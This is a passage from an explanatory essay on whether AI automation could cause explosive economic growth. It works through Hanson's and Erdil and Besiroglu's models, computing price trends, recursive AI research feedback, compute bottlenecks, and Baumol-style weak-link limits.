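These results reflect the chosen numbers more than any real economy. Hanson gave computers a learning exponent of 0.89. With an exponent of 0.88, the same small shift to machines gives a doubling time of about five and a half years. He was right to leave this version out of his headline figure. Whether research by machines could produce such feedback is a separate, large question.

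### Where would the investment come from?

The growth model assumes that investors will pay for all these machines. Hanson had been more sceptical in his 1998 article on whether a singularity was near, which looked at growth from the investors' side.

People will lend for a modest return, about 5% a year in 1995 by one estimate, and a slightly higher return attracts much more capital. A technology that creates only a few excellent projects therefore changes growth little. Rivals race to start each project as soon as it is barely worth doing, and the race uses up the extra profit. Growth takes off only if a technology greatly raises the return on the worst project that still gets funded, which requires improving almost every form of capital at once. Investments must also bring some net benefit to people other than the investors, for instance when others copy a new idea.

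Hanson found it hard to see how any single technology could do this. Computers hadn't, partly because the cost of hardware fell much faster than the cost of training people who understood both computers and the field they were applied to.

Machine workers are a much better candidate for speeding up growth, because nearly every project needs labour. Hanson pointed out in IEEE Spectrum that about two-thirds of income in rich countries goes directly to wages. He also expected machines to remove the need to train each worker, since a firm could train a few machines intensively and copy the best.

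The machines would still need enormous investment. Hanson's 1998 paper assumes that investors demand a return of 3% a year plus the growth rate of consumption per person. If we put that into his growth model, the interest rate rises to about 47%, and the economy has to invest roughly three-quarters of its output, up from about 39% before the machines, leaving only about a quarter for consumption. The high investment and high interest rate are consistent because people who expect to be far richer in a few years will save only at very high returns, which the machines provide.

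### How fast do computer prices fall now?

Hanson's two-year halving time for the price of computing has held up well. The research group Epoch AI divided the computing power of the AI chips sold in each quarter by what buyers paid for them. From 2023 to the end of 2025, computing power per dollar rose by about 49% a year after inflation, doubling every 1.7 years. *To Store or To Regenerate?* (2026), a study of the cost of storing AI-generated content, fitted a trend to the prices of data-centre chips and found that computing got 30% cheaper each year, almost exactly Hanson's rate.

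The price of getting a given result from AI has fallen much faster than the price of chips, because software has improved too. Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025) found in *The Price of Progress* that the cost of reaching a given score on AI tests fell by a factor of five to ten each year.

The table puts these rates into Hanson's equation for an economy with machine workers and leaves his other numbers alone. Growth rates are continuous.

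| Price of computing | Growth rate | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Halves every two years (Hanson) | 45% | 18 months |
| Falls 30% a year (*To Store or To Regenerate?*) | 46% | 18 months |
| Performance per dollar up 49% a year (Epoch AI) | 51% | 16 months |
| Epoch AI's range of 36% to 66% a year | 40% to 64% | 21 to 13 months |
| Cost of a given test score falls 5 to 10 times a year (Gundlach and colleagues) | 190% to 270% | 4 to 3 months |
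| No change | 4.3% | 16 years |

The growth rate passes Davidson's threshold for explosive growth if computer prices halve at least once every 3.7 years, so progress could slow somewhat and growth would still pass the threshold.

But prices have fallen unevenly. Epoch AI puts the fall at only 6% a year from 2023 to mid-2024, which would give growth of 11%. Performance per dollar then roughly doubled each year as a new generation of Nvidia chips replaced the last.

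Many prices rose instead in 2026, after the period Epoch AI's data cover. US computer prices rose nearly 10% in the year to September, according to The Korea Times' *US inflation runs hotter than expected* (2026). CBS News' *Buying a computer?* reports that analysts at Oxford Economics called it the first rise in personal computer prices since the early 1980s and blamed AI companies' demand for memory chips. One Nvidia chip that cost about $8,565 at its launch in March 2025 was later listed at $16,000, according to The New Indian Express' *NVIDIA GPU price rise pushes up AI infrastructure costs*. Even six-year-old chips cost more to rent in October than in January, based on figures from the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz in Asianet Newsable's *NVDA Stock Ticks Higher Overnight*.

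The rises may be temporary, and an economist at Oxford Economics told CBS News that it was too early to tell. But they expose a gap in the model, which assumes that investors can buy any number of computers without pushing up the price. A rush to replace the world's workers would increase demand far more than the present surge has. Chip makers, however, are already expanding about as fast as the model requires, though from a much smaller base. The model's machine workforce grows 2.2-fold a year, while Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* estimates that the computing power of the chips sold each quarter grows 2.5-fold a year.

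A more lasting problem is that P in the equation has to cover the cost of a whole worker. Many jobs need a body as well as a mind, and *Explosive growth from AI automation* (Erdil and Besiroglu, 2023) looks at industrial robots that cost around $100,000 each. If computing gets cheaper every year and robot bodies don't, the body eventually makes up nearly all the cost of a machine worker, and how fast P falls depends mostly on the price of the body. Mass production might make robots cheaper too, but we can't infer that from the price of chips.

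### Building delays, wear and the missing resource

Hanson's model also leaves out the time it takes to build machines and the fact that they wear out. Gigawatt-scale data centres take about two years to build, according to Epoch AI, which is longer than the economy in his model takes to double.

His steady growth rate stays the same even if machines wear out at a constant rate or always arrive two years late. Each machine then has to earn more to be worth buying, which delays the date when machines replace people and lowers output at any given time. But the required earnings still fall as fast as computer prices, so each input grows at the same rate as before. At an interest rate of 47%, though, waiting two years for a machine makes it about two and a half times as expensive.

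The part of production that Hanson leaves unnamed matters much more. His model's three exponents add up to 0.77, so doubling all three inputs raises output by only about 70%. The remaining 0.23 behaves like a fixed resource such as land. Hanson built in these diminishing returns so that growth would stay steady instead of accelerating.

The result is very sensitive to the size of the remainder. When Hanson raised all three exponents by a fifth, the remainder fell to 0.076 and the doubling time to under six months. Lowering the exponent on ordinary capital enough to make the remainder 0.4 reduces growth with machine workers to 26% a year, just short of explosive. The model also assumes that enough of the other inputs can always make up for the fixed resource. Tasks or materials that nothing can replace would slow growth much more.

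Hanson considered his assumption conservative, since growth theorists often prefer constant returns, where doubling every input doubles output. With constant returns, the remainder is zero and his equation no longer works. Growth depends instead on how much people save and how much a machine worker costs.

Erdil and Besiroglu worked out this case with no technical progress and no fall in chip prices. Using figures for the US economy, they found that growth exceeds 30% a year if

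cost of a machine worker ≤ $150,000 × s^(10/7)

where s is the share of output that people save. At a savings rate of 20%, which is ordinary for a rich country, a machine worker can cost up to about $15,000. That happens to be their estimate for 2023 of the hardware needed to match a human brain, if the brain performs 10^15 operations a second. If it performs ten times as many, which they also consider possible, the cost is $150,000 and the economy would have to save everything it produces.

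Delays of a few years changed their result only slightly. Depreciation matters more here than in Hanson's model, because growth comes from saving. If machines lose 30% of their value each year, people have to save 40% of output, as some East Asian countries have done, instead of 20%. The authors don't strongly endorse the calculation, which leaves out the cost of robot bodies and the effect of demand on chip prices.

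If computer prices stay flat, Hanson's equation gives growth of 4.3%, while Erdil and Besiroglu's can give 30%. Both assume that machines can do human work. Most of the difference comes from the 0.23 that Hanson assigned to an input nobody can build more of.

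## Could automated research make growth keep accelerating?

In Hanson's basic model, machine workers raise growth to 45% a year and it stays there, because technology improves at the same pace however large the economy gets. If machines also did the research, a larger economy could pay for more of it, and growth might keep accelerating. Economists have a theory of how this could happen, developed to explain growth in the centuries when more output meant more people.

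### When people supplied the ideas

Ideas matter so much for growth because every factory can use the same design at once, unlike a machine, which only one factory can use at a time. A country that doubled its land, workers and machines could copy every workplace and produce twice as much with the technology it already had. If its technology improved as well, output would more than double. Economists call this increasing returns.

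According to Davidson, increasing returns drove the old loop in which output fed more people, who had more ideas. Kremer found some evidence for this loop by ranking five isolated regions by their population in 10,000 BC. The order exactly matched their ranking by level of technology in 1500, which had a 1 in 120 probability of happening by chance. Davidson makes the fair point that Eurasia also had better plants and animals to domesticate than Australia, so population may not fully explain the match.

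After falling birth rates broke the loop, income per person kept growing steadily while the number of researchers grew exponentially. The number of researchers can't keep growing that way for long once population levels off. Davidson thinks there is about a 75% chance that the growth in researchers explains the steady income growth of the past century. If it does, income growth will slow over the rest of this century unless something replaces the missing researchers.

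Machines might make growth keep accelerating. Economists call an input accumulable if more output leads to more of it. Labour was accumulable when extra food led to extra children, and it would be again if firms could turn output into machines that do human work.

### When does growth accelerate?

Two equations are enough to show what this would do. Let K be the stock of machines of every kind, including the ones that do the work of employees and researchers, and let A be the level of technology. Then

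Y = A · K^(1−θ)

growth rate of A = δ · K^λ · A^(−β)

In the first equation, θ is the share of production that depends on fixed inputs such as land. In the second, which describes research, δ is a constant. If λ is 1, doubling the number of machine researchers doubles the rate of progress. If λ is below 1, the researchers partly duplicate each other's work. The exponent β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. If β is 3 and λ is 1, the same percentage improvement takes eight times as much research each time technology doubles.

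Suppose people invest a constant fraction s of output and machines don't wear out. The stock of machines then grows at the rate s·A·K^(−θ). Writing g_A and g_K for the growth rates of technology and machines, we get two conditions:

- g_A rises over time if λ·g_K > β·g_A
- g_K rises over time if g_A > θ·g_K

Both hold when the ratio g_A/g_K lies between θ and λ/β, which is possible only if

λ/β > θ

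If this is true, the economy moves towards such a ratio by itself and growth accelerates. If λ/β is below θ, growth eventually slows.

If λ = 1, β = 3 and θ = 0.1, then λ/β is 0.33, which is well above θ, so growth accelerates even though ideas get harder to find very quickly. But in the long run, the growth rate of output rises only in proportion to Y^0.15, so an economy ten times larger grows about 40% faster. Starting from today's 3%, growth would take about 200 years to reach 30%. Roodman's estimate from history, an exponent of 0.55, implies a much stronger effect.

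However, replacing workers with machines would already have raised growth, so it is more useful to ask what happens afterwards. The table shows how long growth would take to double from 30% to 60% a year, using continuous rates.

| λ | β | θ | λ/β | Does growth accelerate? | From 30% to 60% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 0.1 | 0.33 | Yes | 11 years |
| 1 | 3 | 0.23 (as in Hanson's model) | 0.33 | Yes | 23 years |
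| 0.5 | 3 | 0.1 | 0.17 | Yes | 35 years |
| 1 | 1 | 0.1 | 1 | Yes | 5 years |
| 1 | 3 | 0.67 | 0.33 | No | Never |

In the first row, the economy becomes about 100 times larger during those 11 years, and it might well run into limits on energy or materials before the acceleration made much difference. At least with these numbers, whether growth rises tenfold depends more on the first jump from replacing workers than on the feedback from research.

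The last row describes an economy in which machines do all the research but people still do the other work. Wages make up about two-thirds of income, and if the number of workers is fixed, labour is in fixed supply, like land, and growth doesn't accelerate. In a review, the economists Trammell and Korinek similarly find that fully automating production would by itself raise growth dramatically, while automating research would make that rise happen sooner but might not cause it alone.

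Several kinds of research can also reinforce each other. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) models two feedback loops, one in which research sectors speed each other up and one in which higher output pays for more research. In a simple simulation based on trends in AI progress, full automation of software research and 5% automation in other sectors lead to infinite growth within six years. This result is far more dramatic than those in the table, probably in large part because software has been improving much faster than technology in general.

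The two-equation model assumes that machines do every job in production and research, including running experiments and getting new inventions into use. If a few essential tasks still need people, those tasks could slow everything else. The model also assumes that research always gets the same share of the machines, that extra machines can always make up for the fixed inputs, and that λ and β stay the same as technology moves far beyond anything people have seen.

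Davidson puts the chance of explosive growth this century at more than 10%. He combines a more than 30% chance that sufficiently advanced AI arrives in time with a more than one in three chance that it would then cause explosive growth. Without such AI, he expects growth to slow.

### Do ideas get harder to find too quickly?

Research has become much less productive in many fields. *Against the singularity hypothesis* (Thorstad 2024) collects several examples. In the 1950s, American regulators approved more than forty new drugs for every billion inflation-adjusted dollars of research spending. By the 2000s, they approved fewer than one. Rich countries spent over 60% more on agricultural research in 1991 than in 1971, but growth in crop yields fell by 15%. In the best-known example, the economist Nicholas Bloom and three co-authors found that chip research became 18 times less productive between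 1971 and 2014.

Thorstad argues that research gets harder because people make the easy discoveries first, so machines would face the same increasingly hard problems. This is convincing, but β already accounts for it. The outcome depends on whether the number of machine researchers grows faster than the difficulty of the problems.

The chip example suggests it could. The number of transistors on a chip doubled about every two years, or roughly 21 times over the period. Research productivity fell 18-fold, so each doubling took only about 14% more research effort than the one before. If twice as many transistors can run twice as many machine researchers, the supply of researchers grows far faster than the effort each doubling requires. In the model's terms, λ/β for chips was about 5. Drug research looks much worse, since spending per drug rose more than fortyfold without a comparable improvement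 in the drugs' effects.

AI software may lie in between. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* compares how fast AI software has improved with how fast research effort, measured by the number of researchers, has grown. It concludes that software has probably improved faster. This matters because a loop that relies on software alone, with a fixed number of chips, needs λ/β above 1 to keep accelerating. That is a higher threshold than the whole economy faces, because better software is then the only source of extra researchers.

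Harder problems might also explain why growth stopped accelerating, in which case machines wouldn't make it accelerate again. Davidson looked into this and thought it unlikely. Several growth models imply that growth would have kept accelerating through the twentieth century if people had kept having more children as they got richer, even with ideas getting harder to find at the rate they did. He still considers the cause uncertain.

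### Growth by addition

A more basic objection is that technology may never have grown exponentially. Economists usually measure technology by total factor productivity (TFP), which is output per combined unit of labour and capital, and assume that TFP rises by some percentage each year. Philippon (2023), in *Additive Growth*, tested this assumption against the alternative that TFP rises by a constant amount.

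If we set American TFP at 1 in 1947, it has risen by about 0.025 a year since. That was 2.5% growth at first, but after forty years TFP had doubled, so the same increase was only 1.25% growth. On this view, the productivity slowdown that puzzles economists happened because a constant increase is a shrinking percentage of a growing total.

Philippon fitted both models to early data and used them to forecast later years. The additive model did better in all 23 countries he studied, over 129 years. The exponential model's errors were 30% to 60% larger in forecasts ten years ahead. He also checked whether luck could explain the postwar American result by simulating thousands of economies that grew exponentially. The additive model did better by as large a margin in only about 2% of them, or 4% of those whose growth happened to slow.

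If productivity keeps rising by constant additions, its growth rate will fall towards zero. But additive growth in the past doesn't rule out acceleration when the number of researchers soars. Philippon says his results suggest that the size of each addition does not depend on the level of technology. In the two-equation model this means β = 1, which is more favourable to acceleration than the β = 3 used in the worked case.

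The evidence is more damaging when we consider research effort, which grew enormously in America after 1930 while the yearly additions to TFP stayed the same size. One explanation is that extra research effort does very little, so λ is close to zero, and no number of machine researchers would help. Another is that problems got harder and took more effort to solve, so β is well above 1. Philippon avoids data on research spending because they miss a lot of innovation, so we can't tell from his tests which explanation is right.

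He does find that the additions sometimes get larger. In American data this happened once in 130 years, around 1930, after electricity had spread through the economy. British data on income per person show two earlier steps up, around 1650 and 1830. Automated research could bring another, but after a single step up the growth rate would jump and then gradually fall.

### The argument about intelligence

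Thorstad mainly criticises a stronger claim than explosive economic growth, namely that machines will improve their own intelligence at an accelerating rate until they are orders of magnitude more intelligent than people. He describes a model of Bostrom's in which intelligence doubles in 7.5 months, grows a thousandfold in 17.9 months and becomes infinite at 18 months. He separates the claim about intelligence from weaker economic claims, which he calls highly contentious but worth taking seriously.

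He argues that an extraordinary claim needs extraordinary evidence, and that a short burst of fast progress doesn't show that the pace will last through many rounds of self-improvement. He also argues that any single slow step, such as building a factory or mining a key material, can delay the whole process. Both arguments also apply to the economy, and they are good reasons to distrust any model in which growth rises smoothly to infinity.

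His argument from performance is weaker. Computing power has grown exponentially while scores at chess and Go have risen only linearly, and he concludes that intelligence grows much more slowly than computing power. But those scores are Elo ratings, and Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, points out that an Elo rating is the logarithm of a more basic measure of strength. A linear rise in Elo is an exponential rise in the odds of beating a given opponent, so whether progress looks linear or exponential depends on the scale we choose.

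The economic loop also works without machines getting more intelligent, if they are as capable as human researchers and become cheaper and more numerous. Ord calls this a "labour explosion".

Thorstad also stresses physical limits. The smallest transistors are only about ten times the width of an atom, and packing them more tightly makes chips overheat. In a rough research note, *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?*, Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill (2025) estimate that chips could become about 200 times more energy-efficient with current methods, and about a million times more efficient before reaching a basic physical limit on ordinary computing. They suggest software could improve by a factor of about 10 trillion.

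The software figure is very uncertain. The estimate starts with a guess that a future model will need 100,000 times as much computing to train as a human brain uses in a lifetime of learning. It then multiplies that by between 10,000 and a trillion, because people spend little of their lives studying and evolution probably didn't find the best possible brain. Even if the total is far too high, physical limits seem unlikely to stop software from improving soon, though practical limits could.

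### Would AI research run out of computing power?

AI researchers need computers to test their ideas. If machines did the thinking but the number of chips stayed the same, they might produce ideas faster than they could test them. Whether this would stop progress depends on how easily thinking can replace computing, for example by designing better experiments or learning from smaller ones.

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure how easily researchers and computing can replace each other, known as their elasticity of substitution, at OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek. Computing became much cheaper relative to salaries between 2014 and 2024, so they looked at how much each company increased its computing per employee in response. If the elasticity is above 1, a shortage of computing slows research but needn't stop progress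 from accelerating. If it is below 1, computing eventually limits the rate of progress however many researchers there are.

They got opposite answers. When they counted research computing directly, the elasticity was 2.58, so thinking could replace computing fairly easily. They then assumed that useful experiments have to be nearly as large as the biggest current models, which have grown so quickly that each experiment has become more expensive even though computing has become cheaper. On that assumption the elasticity was −0.10, which is impossible in theory but not statistically different from zero. An elasticity of zero would mean that more researchers achieve nothing without more computing.

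If the second answer is right, software alone could cause an explosion only if ideas got easier to find as technology advanced. Whitfill and Wu consider this fairly implausible, because human researchers could then cause an explosion without any help.

The data can't settle the question, because there are only 27 observations and no direct figures for research computing. The study assumed it was always a third of the computing that each company used to train its models. Epoch AI later estimated that OpenAI used about nine times as much computing for experiments as for final training runs in 2024. The exact ratio wouldn't matter if it had stayed constant, but nobody outside the companies knows whether it did. The favourable estimate of 2.58 also depends on how computing costs are calculated. A different method gives 0.89, just below the crucial value of 1.

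A shortage of computing is less serious for the whole economy than for software alone, because people can build more chips. The feedback would then depend on expanding factories and power stations, which is slower than rewriting software. 80,000 Hours' *How AI-driven feedback loops could make things very crazy, very fast* suggests that these broader loops may take five to twenty years, compared with a few months for algorithms.

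### How fast can each round get?

The equations above treat improvement as continuous, so that each tiny advance immediately helps to produce the next. But someone has to design a new AI system, train it and put it to work before it can contribute to its successor. Ord calls the time this takes the generation time, and shows that it determines whether growth can become infinite.

An example he takes from the AI pioneer Ray Solomonoff shows why. Suppose machine researchers take two years to double the speed of computers. They then run twice as fast, so the next doubling takes one year and the one after that takes six months. If this pattern continues, infinitely many doublings fit into four years. Now suppose that no doubling can take less than three months, because factories and experiments need at least that long. Once doublings reach that limit, computers become 16 times faster every year,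 but the growth rate stops rising.

If every round of improvement takes at least some minimum time, only finitely many rounds fit into any finite period. Each round adds a finite amount, so the total stays finite. To reach infinity in a finite time, the time per round has to shrink towards zero quickly enough for infinitely many rounds to fit.

Ord thinks automated research is very unlikely to make growth keep accelerating. Developing a successor to today's most advanced chip-making machines might take decades, and designing a better training process takes months. Some improvements to the software around a model take seconds, but they are only a small part of what makes AI better and would soon run out if nothing else changed.

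Ord instead expects three phases. Growth speeds up as machines take over research and each round gets shorter, then settles at a fast but finite exponential rate, and finally levels off as AI approaches some limit. The second phase depends on each round bringing about the same percentage improvement, which Ord finds plausible. If the percentage rose with each round, growth could keep accelerating, though a minimum time per round would still prevent it from becoming infinite.

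This is a good objection to models that reach infinity within a few years, but a much weaker one to the claim that growth could rise tenfold. Ord himself warns that if AI research ran ten times faster, each year would bring a decade of progress, which he thinks would be dangerous even without further acceleration.

### Is AI speeding up research yet?

In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, published in September 2026, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues worked out how much AI would have to help AI researchers for progress to accelerate without any extra people or computing. They measured AI's abilities with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many tests, and found that each extra point would have to make research about 15% more productive.

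The calculation multiplies three numbers, and progress accelerates if the result is above 1:

- The first is λ/β for AI software. They put it at 1, because the efficiency of AI algorithms and the research effort behind them have both been tripling every year.
- The second is how much each extra point on the index raises research productivity, which nobody has measured properly.
- The third is how strongly better algorithms raise the index, which they put at 6.5.

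The second number therefore has to be at least 1/6.5, or about 15% a point. The estimate comes from comparing Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025, with Claude Opus 4.8, which scores 16 points higher. Engineers at Anthropic reported in a survey that AI had made them about four times as productive. Spread over 16 points, that is 9% a point, which is below the threshold. Reaching it would have taken roughly a tenfold gain.

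Both sides of this comparison are uncertain. Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely too high, and a wider survey of technical workers found gains of 1.4 to 2 times, which would be only 2% to 4% a point. But they also cite an estimate that algorithms have been improving tenfold a year instead of threefold. With that figure and no other changes, the threshold falls to about 7%, and 9% would be enough. Their conclusion that AI progress isn't yet sustaining its own acceleration seems only slightly more likely to be right than wrong. They also think the benefit per point has been rising.

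AI companies are using AI much more in their own research. Cunningham and colleagues cite a July 2026 statement from OpenAI that the share of its research computing used to run AI to write code had grown 100-fold in six months. They also cite a report from Anthropic that lines of code merged per engineer per day rose about eightfold between 2024 and the second quarter of 2026.

Neither figure shows that progress is accelerating. A share can grow 100-fold if it starts close to zero, and more code doesn't necessarily mean better AI. If ideas keep getting harder to find, a lab needs more and more research effort just to keep progress steady, so AI could be supplying much of that effort without progress speeding up.

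There is better evidence that machines can make discoveries of their own. Ord mentions 2022 research in which AI found a more efficient way to multiply matrices, a calculation that neural networks perform constantly. Whitfill and Wu cite AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system whose discoveries cut the training time of large language models by 1%. Cunningham and colleagues reviewed later company tests in which AI models generally beat people at optimization problems, even when the people had 8 to 40 hours, but did poorly on complex debugging.

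AI models also seem to be getting better at judging what to try next. Anthropic compared its models' decisions in AI research with those of human researchers. Claude Mythos Preview did better than the researchers 64% of the time in April 2026, up from 50% for the Claude models released in 2025.

But AI research is an unusually favourable case. A new algorithm needs no laboratory, and a computer can measure how well it works. Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to advance fastest in work that is easy to check, including software and mathematics, and they warn that progress there could accelerate without the rest of the economy following. A new drug has to go through trials in people, and a new battery needs a factory. Research could make the whole economy accelerate only if machines sped up that slower work too.

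## What would hold growth back when most tasks are automated?

Even if machines did most of an economy's work almost for free, the work they couldn't do might still keep growth slow. Economists call that remaining work a bottleneck, and it is the main reason many of them doubt that growth could rise tenfold. Much of the argument depends on a few numbers that nobody has measured well.

### Baumol's cost disease

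Factories make televisions more cheaply every year, but a nurse can look after only about as many patients as before. Hospitals still have to raise nurses' pay, or the nurses would leave for other jobs. Nursing therefore gets more expensive compared with televisions and takes up more of people's spending. The economist William Baumol described this pattern, now called Baumol's cost disease, in 1967. It means that as an industry's products get cheap, further progress in that industry adds less to overall growth.

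A technology can become far more powerful while its share of income falls, as has already happened with computers. A chip now holds about 50 million times as many transistors as in the 1970s. Yet Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, found that computers' share of American business income has fallen from about 4.3% around 2000 to 3.0%. Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026) reports that average American income has grown by about 2% a year since 1870, even as electrification, antibiotics and the internet arrived.

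Charles Jones, an economist at Stanford, calls the slow tasks weak links. His work with Christopher Tonetti uses the CES formula that Hanson used to join his growth modes, but applies it to tasks:

Y = (Y₁^((σ−1)/σ) + Y₂^((σ−1)/σ) + …)^(σ/(σ−1))

Y₁, Y₂ and so on are the amounts of each task, and σ is the elasticity of substitution between tasks. If σ is zero, more of one task can't make up for less of another, just as extra wheels can't replace a car's missing engine. If σ is between 0 and 1, the exponent inside the brackets is negative, so a task's term in the sum shrinks toward zero as machines do more of it without limit. Total output stays finite and depends on the remaining tasks.

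Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones had earlier used this idea to model AI. In their model, growth can stay steady even when machines do nearly everything, but it could explode if machines took over all production and all research.

### When machines do 80% of tasks

Suppose an economy has 100 equally important tasks, with workers spread evenly among them. Machines then take over 80 tasks and can do as much of each as anyone wants. All the workers move to the other 20 tasks, so each of those has five times as many people as before.

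If σ is zero, output rises 5-fold, because people do five times as much of the 20 remaining tasks and machines easily keep up. If σ is 0.5, abundant machine work also makes up for some of the scarce human work, and output rises 25-fold. The general formula, from Erdil and Besiroglu, is

gain = (1/f)^(1/(1−σ))

where f is the fraction of tasks left to people, here 0.2.

| Elasticity σ | Gain if workers stay in their old tasks | Gain if they all move |
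|---|---|---|
| 0 | none | 5-fold |
| 0.3 | 2-fold | 10-fold |
| 0.5 | 5-fold | 25-fold |
| 0.7 | 43-fold | 214-fold |

Ten years of growth at 30% would make an economy almost 14 times larger. A 25-fold gain would average 38% a year if spread over ten years, which counts as explosive, but only about 8% if spread over forty. A 5-fold gain would have to arrive within about six years to count as explosive.

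Each of these gains happens only once. Afterwards, growth falls to the rate at which people improve at the last 20 tasks, which Jones and Tonetti put at 0.5% a year. A decade of explosive growth could therefore end in an economy that grows more slowly than today's.

Some published estimates are surprisingly small because they assume, as in the column for workers who stay put, that displaced workers don't move to other jobs. Jones and Tonetti calculate that unlimited free software would raise American output by 2% at most if σ is no higher than 0.5, because software makes up only 2% of the economy. Unlimited desk work, which they take to be a third of the economy, would raise output by less than a fifth if σ is 0.3. Both calculations leave everyone else's work unchanged. If the displaced office workers all became equally good electricians and nurses, with enough equipment, the gain would be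 nearly 80%. With realistic retraining, the gain would probably be somewhere between these last two figures.

The example is also too generous because it assumes machines can do unlimited work. Erdil and Besiroglu estimated in 2023 that all the world's computing hardware could run at most 100 million simulated workers. The world would need far more chips before full automation raised output much.

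In Hanson's variation with human-only jobs, the economy could keep growing fast because those jobs' share of production stayed fixed, which implies an elasticity of substitution (σ) of 1. If σ is below 1, the share of spending that goes to human work rises as everything else gets cheaper, and growth slows.

### How fast would machines have to take over?

The speed of automation matters as much as σ. If σ is 0.5 and machines take over one more percentage point of all tasks every year, growth is 2% in the first year, 4% when machines do half the tasks, and 31% in the year their share goes from 92% to 93%. The last tasks are the most valuable because they hold back everything else, which is why Erdil and Besiroglu find it hard to imagine full automation without explosive growth.

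If machines instead take over 1% of the *remaining* human tasks each year, growth stays at 2% forever.

In *The Great Inflection?*, a 2023 debate, Clancy and Besiroglu disagreed mainly about which path AI would follow. Matt Clancy, an economist who studies innovation, described a version of the Aghion, Jones and Jones model in which every research task must be done before technology can advance. Each task needs 1% more work every year because discoveries get harder. Machines take over 1% of the tasks each year, which frees 1% of the researchers to help with the rest. The two effects cancel out, so growth stays at 2%.

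The historical estimates favour Clancy's view. According to Jones and Tonetti, machines did 33% of the tasks in American business in 1950, 55% in 1975, 72% in 2000 and 81% in 2023. In each of these periods, machines took over an average of between 1.6% and 1.9% of the remaining human tasks per year. With σ at 0.3, growth of 30% would require them to take over about a sixth of the remaining tasks every year, ten times the historical pace.

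But these figures are shaky. The researchers got them by asking ChatGPT's research tool to list tasks and judge when machines took them over, and they call the measurement "heroic". When they halved the rate of automation, their minimum estimate of how much faster machines improve than people fell from 3.6 percentage points a year to 0.1.

Tamay Besiroglu argued that AI would differ from past machines, which each automated a small piece of production and required expensive reorganization by firms. An AI able to do anything a person can could take over many tasks at once. The computing power used to train AI had also doubled every six months for a decade. He expected there to be enough computing power to automate 90% of tasks within a few decades of having enough for the first 20%.

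Even that pace would not be enough by itself for explosive growth. If the share of tasks automated rose from 20% to 90% over thirty years, the formula gives average growth of about 10% a year with σ at 0.3 and 15% with σ at 0.5. Explosive growth would require faster automation or automating the last tenth of tasks, which Besiroglu also expected machines to learn.

Jones and Tonetti simulated two futures in which automation produces ideas and ideas produce more automation. In the first, machines across the economy keep improving at their historical rate, and growth reaches only 2.5% by 2075. In the second, they improve as fast as machines in the computer industry have, and growth is close to 10% by 2040. Income then becomes infinite before 2060 unless some essential tasks always need people. A later version apparently raised the 2040 figure, since Bayesian Investor's *Weak links and limits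 to economic growth* (2026) gives it as 13%. The blogger expects at least 30% by then, because they think automation will come earlier than Jones assumes.

So in the weak-links model, growth can still explode, but only once nearly all the weak links are gone. Jones (2026) reaches the same conclusion in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) finds the same problem inside AI research, where progress slows if the share of tasks that only people can do shrinks too slowly. But *Bridging Distant Ideas* (2026) points to a competing model by Davidson and others, in which growth can become infinite despite bottlenecks if automation advances fast enough.

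In *Why economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, Coey (2026) makes the best criticism of the simulations. New ideas in the model improve machines at every task by the same proportion, whereas real investors would aim research at the bottlenecks, where the profits are largest. Coey also wants the model to include digital workers, whose numbers grow with investment. The model's machines already multiply that way, so this addition matters less than it seems. Their poor performance on the hardest tasks holds them back.

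In response to the point about investors, Clancy argued that rising wages have rewarded firms for automating bottlenecks for more than a century and that research spending has grown enormously, yet growth hasn't sped up.

### Nine objections and their odds

In the most systematic review of such arguments, Erdil and Besiroglu give three reasons to expect explosive growth. Machine researchers could restore the old feedback loop between output and ideas, the machine workforce could grow very fast, and rapid automation could bring a large one-time gain even if people still did some tasks. They then estimate how likely each of nine objections is to prevent explosive growth once AI can replace most workers.

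| Objection | Chance that it blocks explosive growth | Their main reply |
|---|---|---|
| Governments restrict AI | 10–33% | The gains would be too tempting |
| Land, energy or equipment runs short | 10–33% | Output could grow about 100-fold first |
| Automation is slow | 10–33% | It would take 30 to 40 years at most |
| AI is too unreliable or unsafe to use widely | 10–33% | People would have to keep about a quarter of all tasks |
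| Official statistics miss the growth | 10–33% | Errors in past estimates mostly cancel out |
| Research gets too hard | 1–10% | More machine workers could be enough |
| People prefer human service | 1–10% | It affects too few tasks |
| Earlier inventions didn't speed up growth | 1–10% | None of them could replace workers in general |
| Physics sets limits | 1–10% | The limits are too far away to matter this century |

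*Explosive Growth from AI*, Epoch AI's summary of its own research, lists regulation, slow automation and the difficulty of aligning AI as the strongest objections to explosive growth. It puts the chance of such growth this century at about even if AI that can automate most tasks arrives, and calls any estimate below 20% unreasonably low.

Those odds are higher than the table suggests. If the objections were independent, the midpoints of the ranges would imply only about a one in four chance that none of them succeeds. Erdil and Besiroglu get to even odds because they expect the objections to succeed or fail together. For example, if AI is very good at solving problems, it should help people get round several bottlenecks at once. This is reasonable, but it makes their estimate depend heavily on how useful great intelligence is, which they list as an open question.

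They also consider a broader reason for caution. Growth rates rose about thirtyfold after the start of farming before population growth became the new limit. Assuming one bottleneck per thirtyfold speed-up, they estimate a 40% chance that another appears before growth rises tenfold again. They lower this figure because they can't find a plausible candidate, but the calculation is meant to allow for bottlenecks that nobody has identified.

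### Experiments, permits and factories

Clancy expected "a billion little bottlenecks" to add up, though he doubted that any single obstacle would stop explosive growth. Crops take a season to grow, and diseases progress at their own speed no matter how many researchers study them. A robot may have to learn a trade as slowly as an apprentice if nobody has recorded how to do it. Some intelligence would also go into contests where rivals' efforts cancel out, such as advertising campaigns or patent disputes. Clancy saw a 10% to 20% chance of growth at ten times the past century's rate for at least a decade, while Besiroglu put the chance at 65%.

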